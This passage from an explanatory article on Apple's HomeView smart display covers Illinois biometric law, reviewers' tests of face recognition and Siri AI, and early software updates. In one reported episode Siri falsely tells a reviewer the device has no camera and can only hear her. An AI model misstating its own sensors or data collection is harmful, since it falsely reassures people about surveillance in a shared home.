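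| Choice | Optional | Users can't turn it off, according to the plaintiffs | Enrollment is optional, but guests have no such step |
| Where the data is | The user's own device | The user's own device | HomeView |
| State of the law | Apple won on appeal in 2022 | Class action going ahead in 2026 | No known ruling |

Apple's position looks much as it did in *Barnett* for the person who buys HomeView and enrolls, but a little weaker for the rest of the household. If Ana bought the device, Ben's template is on Ana's device, so the idea that users hold their own data on their own devices fits him less well. Apple could avoid most of the problem by getting everyone's written release during enrollment, which costs almost nothing with an electronic signature.

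The main legal uncertainty concerns guests. *Apple’s Home Hub and the Ambient Biometric Trap* (Cohen, 2026) argued before the launch that *Barnett* might not protect a device that scans whoever walks past, because passers-by don't start the scan themselves as people do when they unlock a phone. Cohen cites the researcher Travis Gilly, who considers written consent impossible for systems that scan people continuously. That is too strong for residents, who can sign when they enroll, but it is accurate for guests. Apple could respond that it doesn't "collect" or "possess" a momentary face print that stays on somebody else's device. Neither *Barnett* nor *Hazlitt* settles that question, since the data in both cases stayed on the device.

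*Barnett* also implies that if the user of the device, not Apple, collects the face data, the duty to get a release might fall on the user. The law applies to any "private entity", which it defines to include any individual. It would be surprising if a court made a homeowner pay $1,000 for collecting a guest's face data without a release, but the wording doesn't clearly exclude it.

The first rulings about people who never enrolled may come in cases against other companies. SmarterArticles describes three proposed class actions, one against Amazon and two against Google, over cameras and doorbells that learn the faces of couriers and neighbors. Both companies have turned the features off in Illinois and say the data is protected and stays on the device. Unlike HomeView, those products keep profiles of strangers, so a ruling against Amazon and Google might not affect Apple. But if a court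 decided that even briefly scanning a passer-by's face counts as collecting it, guests in a home with HomeView would be in much the same position as the couriers.

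## How the features worked in reviewers' homes

Most reviews appeared on November 12, the day before HomeView went on sale. Reviewers gave widely different scores but agreed fairly well about the personal features. They found that HomeView was usually good at recognizing who was in front of it, but Siri AI was much worse at doing what that person asked.

### Who tested it

The tests were short, and most took place in kitchens. *HomeView review* (Snell, 2026) describes a week with a tabletop model in a kitchen that had held Google and Amazon displays for years. *Apple HomeView smart home hub review* (Horaczek, 2026) also describes about a week with a tabletop model on the kitchen counter. Jacob Krol used two devices for TechRadar's *I lived with two Apple HomeViews for 8 days*. *I tested the Apple HomeView for a week* (Prospero, 2026) compares HomeView directly with an Amazon smart display.

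*HomeView Reviews* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two other week-long tests that show more about household use. John Gruber enrolled along with his wife and son and used HomeView with them. The technology journalist Joanna Stern put it at the center of her household and set it three challenges, including one in which she disguised herself as the father from Apple's HomeView commercial.

The reviewers write about technology for a living, so most of them probably had recent iPhones, good Wi-Fi and few problems with setup. Their results are likely to be better than a family with older phones would get, though reviewers also deliberately look for problems, which most families don't do.

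### Faces and voices

Stern concluded that face recognition works well, according to Slashdot's *Siri Glitches Ruin Reviewer's Test of Apple's New 'HomeView' Smart Speaker* (2026), which transcribes parts of her video. Her praise carries some weight because she was harsh about almost everything else to do with Siri. Prospero was disappointed with HomeView overall but listed the personalized home views among its strengths. In T3's *Apple HomeView review*, Wilmot (2026) praises the device for recognizing up to six household members and keeping their information separate. The number six probably comes from Apple and not from testing, since Apple advertises the same limit and few reviewers have six people to enroll.

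The actor in the commercial presumably isn't enrolled in Stern's home, so disguising herself as him couldn't open anybody's messages. The disguise could only test for missed matches, by showing whether HomeView still recognized Stern. To test for false matches, she would have had to look like someone who was enrolled. Slashdot gives only her general conclusion, not how HomeView responded to the disguise.

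*Apple HomeView Review Roundup* (Voorhees, 2026) summarizes the review by Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge, who found user authentication clunky at times. The camera may have missed her face, or her phone may not have been unlocked recently enough. Both problems would feel much the same to someone waiting for a calendar to appear, but better light helps only with the first, while the second requires unlocking the phone again.

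Gizchina's *Apple HomeView Has a Great Screen and Weak Siri* (2026) reports that, according to Apple's support pages, HomeView may not recognize people wearing sunglasses. This is a small problem in a kitchen, but it suggests that the matching depends a good deal on the area around the eyes.

Voice recognition worked less well than face recognition in Stern's home. She complained that Siri sometimes "doesn't get the voice recognition right". Siri may have misheard her words and given a wrong answer, or it may have misidentified the speaker, in which case it could have used the wrong person's data. The first reading is more likely because the complaint appears in a list of ordinary annoyances.

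### Messages left on the screen

Tuohy's review also contains the most serious privacy finding. According to Voorhees, another person could sometimes still view personal information, such as text messages, after Tuohy had walked away.

HomeView identified the right person and showed the right messages, but didn't hide them soon enough. Apple could fix this in an update by having HomeView return to the household screen sooner.

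Tuohy also found it awkward at times to get into personal content, so Apple may have set stricter rules for opening it than for closing it.

Gizchina wrote that the reviews it found focused on Siri and not on a clear privacy flaw, even though it links to The Verge's review. Apple promised that personal content would stay private from others in the household, but in this case a messages app stayed open. The flaw is easy to overlook because it resembles leaving a laptop unlocked and doesn't look like a security failure. Voorhees's summary doesn't state how often this happens or how many seconds the screen takes to clear.

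Wilmot's praise for keeping information separate is consistent with all of this, because HomeView can reliably show each person their own messages and still leave them on screen for the next person to read. Until Apple changes the timing, people who share a home should probably return to the household screen manually before leaving the room.

Prospero also complained that HomeView has no physical button to turn off the camera or microphones, so a household has to rely on the software settings for privacy.

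### Getting information from the phone

Several reviewers confirm that HomeView can recognize a person and show information from their phone. Stern mentioned in passing that it recognized her face and pulled up "all sorts of information" from her phone. Krol listed the personalized experience and "genuinely useful" Siri AI among the reasons to buy. This is decent evidence that the basic connection works outside Apple's demonstration rooms.

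According to Gizchina, Steele's Engadget review found that when the iPhone was out of range, Siri got worse and fell back on general answers. Apple intended Siri to lose access to personal information then, but the general answers are odd. For example, someone whose phone is in the car might ask for the soup recipe their sister sent and get a different soup recipe. They may not notice the substitution, or may conclude that Siri can't find messages at all. It would be more helpful for Siri to say that HomeView can't reach the phone. This example is a guess, because Gizchina doesn't give the questions Steele asked.

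No reviewer is known to have repeated either October demonstration on a HomeView, finding a recipe in a text message or looking up a friend's arrival time, though someone may well have tried. Plenty of people use the device for recipes. Voorhees reports that Chance Miller of 9to5Mac used it daily for recipes, timers, music, photos and requests to Siri. But showing a recipe on the screen is much easier for the software than finding one in two years of texts.

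The closest thing to a repeat of Apple's demonstrations is an earlier test on an iPhone. In June the Cult of Mac writer tried to replicate the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's keynote with early test software. Asked whether the new Siri was useful, he answered "a resounding 'yes.'" However, he was holding the device that contained his messages, and nobody else was trying to use it. HomeView must first hear the request from across a room, identify the speaker and reach a second device over Wi-Fi before it gets to the point where his test began.

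### Several steps in one request

Both October demonstrations depended on Siri combining steps, the ability that fared worst in reviewers' tests. Gizchina reports that Stern found Siri failing at multi-step home tasks. The coffee maker scene showed a task of this type.

Slashdot reports that Stern thought the smart-home features worked well overall. The two accounts are consistent if HomeView handled single commands, such as turning on a light, but had trouble when she combined them. Neither account gives the number of attempts, so the longer tasks may have failed most of the time or only often enough to annoy her.

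In a separate test, Tom's Guide compared Siri with Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini. Asked about an Audrey Hepburn film set in Rome, Siri answered with a list of Christmas movies, according to Gizchina. The film was presumably *Roman Holiday*, and Siri may have correctly worked out the title and then searched for "holiday" movies. If so, the mistake shows how a chain of steps can fail at an easy step after a harder one succeeds. Siri also gave shorter answers than its rivals and could not finish some tasks. Gizchina doesn't make clear whether the comparison used a HomeView or another Apple device.

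Buyers reported problems with much simpler requests. Tsai quotes a MacRumors article from November 16 on owners who had trouble with Siri, timers and music playback. iMore's *Apple HomeView's first few days* (2026) collected comments from three Reddit discussions and also found people struggling to get a timer to work. iMore didn't verify the accounts, and people are more likely to post about a timer when it fails. Still, setting a timer takes one step and no private data. If HomeView sometimes fails at that, a request that includes a message search, a web lookup and a change to a list can't be very dependable.

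The three satisfied owners quoted by iMore mention calls, timers, recipes, music, the doorbell camera, thermostats and lights. One liked that the children could call their grandparents without borrowing a phone. None mentions asking Siri about a message. Three comments are weak evidence, but they suggest that people can be happy with HomeView while hardly using the feature Apple put at the center of its launch.

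Gruber got three people recognized, and his family then had, in his words, a week of "Well, now what?" The recognition apparently worked well enough, but the family didn't find much to do with it.

### The garage door and the missing camera

The best-documented failure of the launch occurred when Stern asked Siri on HomeView to open her garage. Siri replied that it couldn't help with that on this device and that she should use the Home app, which HomeView has. She rephrased the request twice and got the same response.

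Siri on HomeView currently won't unlock doors or open a garage by voice. Apple told a reviewer that this was deliberate, because someone outside could shout the command. Residents have to tap the screen instead.

Stern thought the rule made little sense, because HomeView had recognized her face and was willing to show her private information but wouldn't open her garage. One reasonable answer is that letting the wrong person into the house is more dangerous than showing them an appointment on the calendar, and it's normal to ask for better proof of identity before doing the more dangerous thing. But her objection does defeat the specific reason Apple gave, which concerned a stranger shouting through a window. That person isn't standing in front of the camera, so a rule that required a recognized face at the moment of the command would keep the stranger out and let Stern in.

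Apple seems to have accepted this. A spokesperson told her that a December update would let HomeView open garage doors and other locks by voice once it had recognized a user. Slashdot's account doesn't specify whether a familiar voice will be enough or the camera must also see the person. Much of the security depends on this, because a recording can imitate a voice and relatives can sound alike.

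Stern then protested that Siri could see her face, and Siri answered that it had no camera. When she asked again, it said the device had no camera and could only hear her. It also told her to use an iPhone or Apple Watch to unlock the door, although according to Apple she could have tapped the screen in front of her.

Apple called this a fault and promised to fix it in the same update. It probably happened because the language model that produces Siri's replies is separate from the software that recognizes faces. The model seems to have had no information about how HomeView had identified Stern, or even which device it was running on, so it made up a plausible description of a speaker without a screen.

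Stern played Siri's wrong answer for laughs, but the error is more serious than it would be on most subjects because the device has an always-available camera in a shared room. A houseguest who wants to know whether the display can see them will naturally ask it, and Siri's answer to Stern would have falsely reassured them. People should get facts about HomeView's camera and data from Apple's written documentation, not from Siri.

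### Slow answers and the wrong Siri

Snell called HomeView fast and responsive to touch, unlike the slow Google and Amazon displays it replaced. Krol liked Siri AI but found that some spoken requests took longer than they should.

In the only specific timing reported, Siri took three minutes to tell Stern's young son what 10 times 40 was. The question doesn't require messages, a calendar or a web search, so the connection to a phone can't easily explain the delay. Siri probably got stuck on the device or while waiting for a server. Three minutes is surely an extreme case, since Stern singled it out, but she also complained that Siri was generally slow and got stuck "thinking". A recognized person who only wants to know when their next appointment is may well find it quicker to tap the calendar than to ask.

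Other Apple devices in the room also often responded to requests Stern meant for HomeView, and sometimes they set each other off, a problem an ordinary speed test would miss. In one exchange, her iPhone responded to something HomeView had announced aloud, then reported that it had installed the Apple Support app. When she muttered that she could cry, the iPhone suggested that she talk to a friend or a professional.

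Apple avoided this problem on stage because it could choose which devices were within earshot. In a real home, the device that answers determines which personal data Siri searches. If Ben asks HomeView about his appointment and Ana's iPad replies from the kitchen table, it doesn't help that HomeView recognized Ben's face. Households with many Apple devices are the most likely to buy HomeView and the most exposed to this problem.

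### Why the verdicts differ

The published scores range from Prospero's 2.5 out of 5 to Steele's 8.4 out of 10, with Krol's 4 out of 5 and Tuohy's 7 out of 10 in between. These scores are a poor guide to the personal features. According to Voorhees, Prospero was disappointed largely because HomeView isn't a small television, which is mostly irrelevant to a reader who cares only about messages and calendars. That reader would learn more from what Prospero and Krol each wrote about Siri.

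Krol considered Siri AI much smarter than before, while Prospero considered it weaker than Alexa+. Both can be right, since Krol compared the new Siri with the old one and Prospero compared it with a rival running on a display nearby. Stern thought Siri had improved this year and found it useful for some things on an iPhone, but not good enough for a device that is supposed to run a home.

The homes were also very different. Stern has a smart lock, a special garage opener, motorized shades and a small computer in the basement that connects Ring and Nest products to Apple's system. Few families use such a workaround, and it may have caused some of her trouble with longer tasks. It did not cause the garage refusal, since Apple confirmed the reason for that, or the missing camera, which Apple admitted.

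Chance also affects reviewers' impressions when software is inconsistent. Snell wrote that Siri AI sometimes "seems to go off in its own world" and at other times works just as Apple advertises. Two people testing it in identical homes could form opposite opinions, depending on which days they tried their most important requests.

Siri AI on HomeView was still a beta. The label is a fair warning that answers may be wrong, but it doesn't excuse much, because Apple was charging full price for a device it had built around the assistant.

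### Updates since the launch

Apple issued its first fix on November 18, five days after sales began. Tsai (2026), in *homeOS 27.2.1*, quotes the release notes, which list three bugs. Setting up a shared photo album on the Photos face could stop HomeView from downloading support for Siri, which left the owner without Siri. Pairing HomeView with an iPhone or iPad running a test version of the next system software, 27.3, could make Siri requests fail. Connecting another home hub could remove HomeView from the home.

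The second bug may have affected technology enthusiasts more than others, since they are the people who install test software on their phones. It could account for some of the early complaints online. The first might be related to Stern's experience, because her HomeView announced that it was downloading support for Siri. But Siri answered many of her questions, so the download must have finished. Neither bug explains a false statement about a camera.

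Apple released a second update, 27.2.2, for both the tabletop and wall-mounted models on December 2 (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Releases HomeView Software 27.2.2*). Caruana (2026), in *HomeView 27.2.2*, took two bug-fix releases in three weeks as a sign of a rough launch. That seems fair given the reviews, although owners would have been worse off if Apple had waited.

It is unclear whether 27.2.2 includes the changes Apple promised Stern. *HomeView Reviews Are In, and Apple Promises a December Siri Fix* (Qureshi, 2026) reported the promise on the day the reviews came out, and 27.2.2 arrived only days into December. Opening a lock by voice is more a new ability than a bug fix, so Apple may be saving it for a later release. Owners can find out by asking Siri to open the garage and then asking whether it has a camera.

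### What a week can't measure

In a week, a reviewer can notice that Siri is unreliable but can't measure its failure rate precisely. Suppose a reviewer makes 20 requests a day and logs 14 failures among the week's 140 requests. The observed failure rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 16%.

That range makes a big difference to a long task. If each of the six stages in the recipe demonstration failed at a rate within that range, the whole task would work between about 35% (0.84⁶) and 69% (0.94⁶) of the time. So even a diligent reviewer couldn't tell whether the recipe task succeeds one time in three or two times in three. Snell's "sometimes" and Stern's comparison of Siri to a Magic 8 Ball are probably accurate, but they aren't counts, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

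The problem is worse for face recognition, where the most harmful mistakes should be rare. If a reviewer's home has three people enrolled and a visiting friend looks at the screen 20 times in one evening, the system makes 60 comparisons. At a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, which would be alarmingly high for private messages, the friend would still have about a 94% chance of never being mistaken for a resident (0.999⁶⁰). At 1 in 50,000, the chance is about 99.9%. In both cases, the reviewer would almost certainly report that recognition worked perfectly. Five reviewers who each had such an evening would together have about a 74% chance of seeing no mistake even at the higher rate.

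Reviewers' praise for HomeView's face recognition shows that it rarely fails to recognize its owners, since people notice such failures within days. The praise is much weaker evidence that it rejects impostors, and weakest for siblings and other relatives who look alike, because a reviewer may not have any at home.

A week-long test is also too short to show some changes. As children grow, their faces look less like the templates their parents enrolled, and people grow beards or get new glasses. Families also become less careful, and within months they will be shouting commands from across the kitchen with their backs to the screen. In the first week they face the screen and speak clearly, because the device is new and someone in the house is writing about it.
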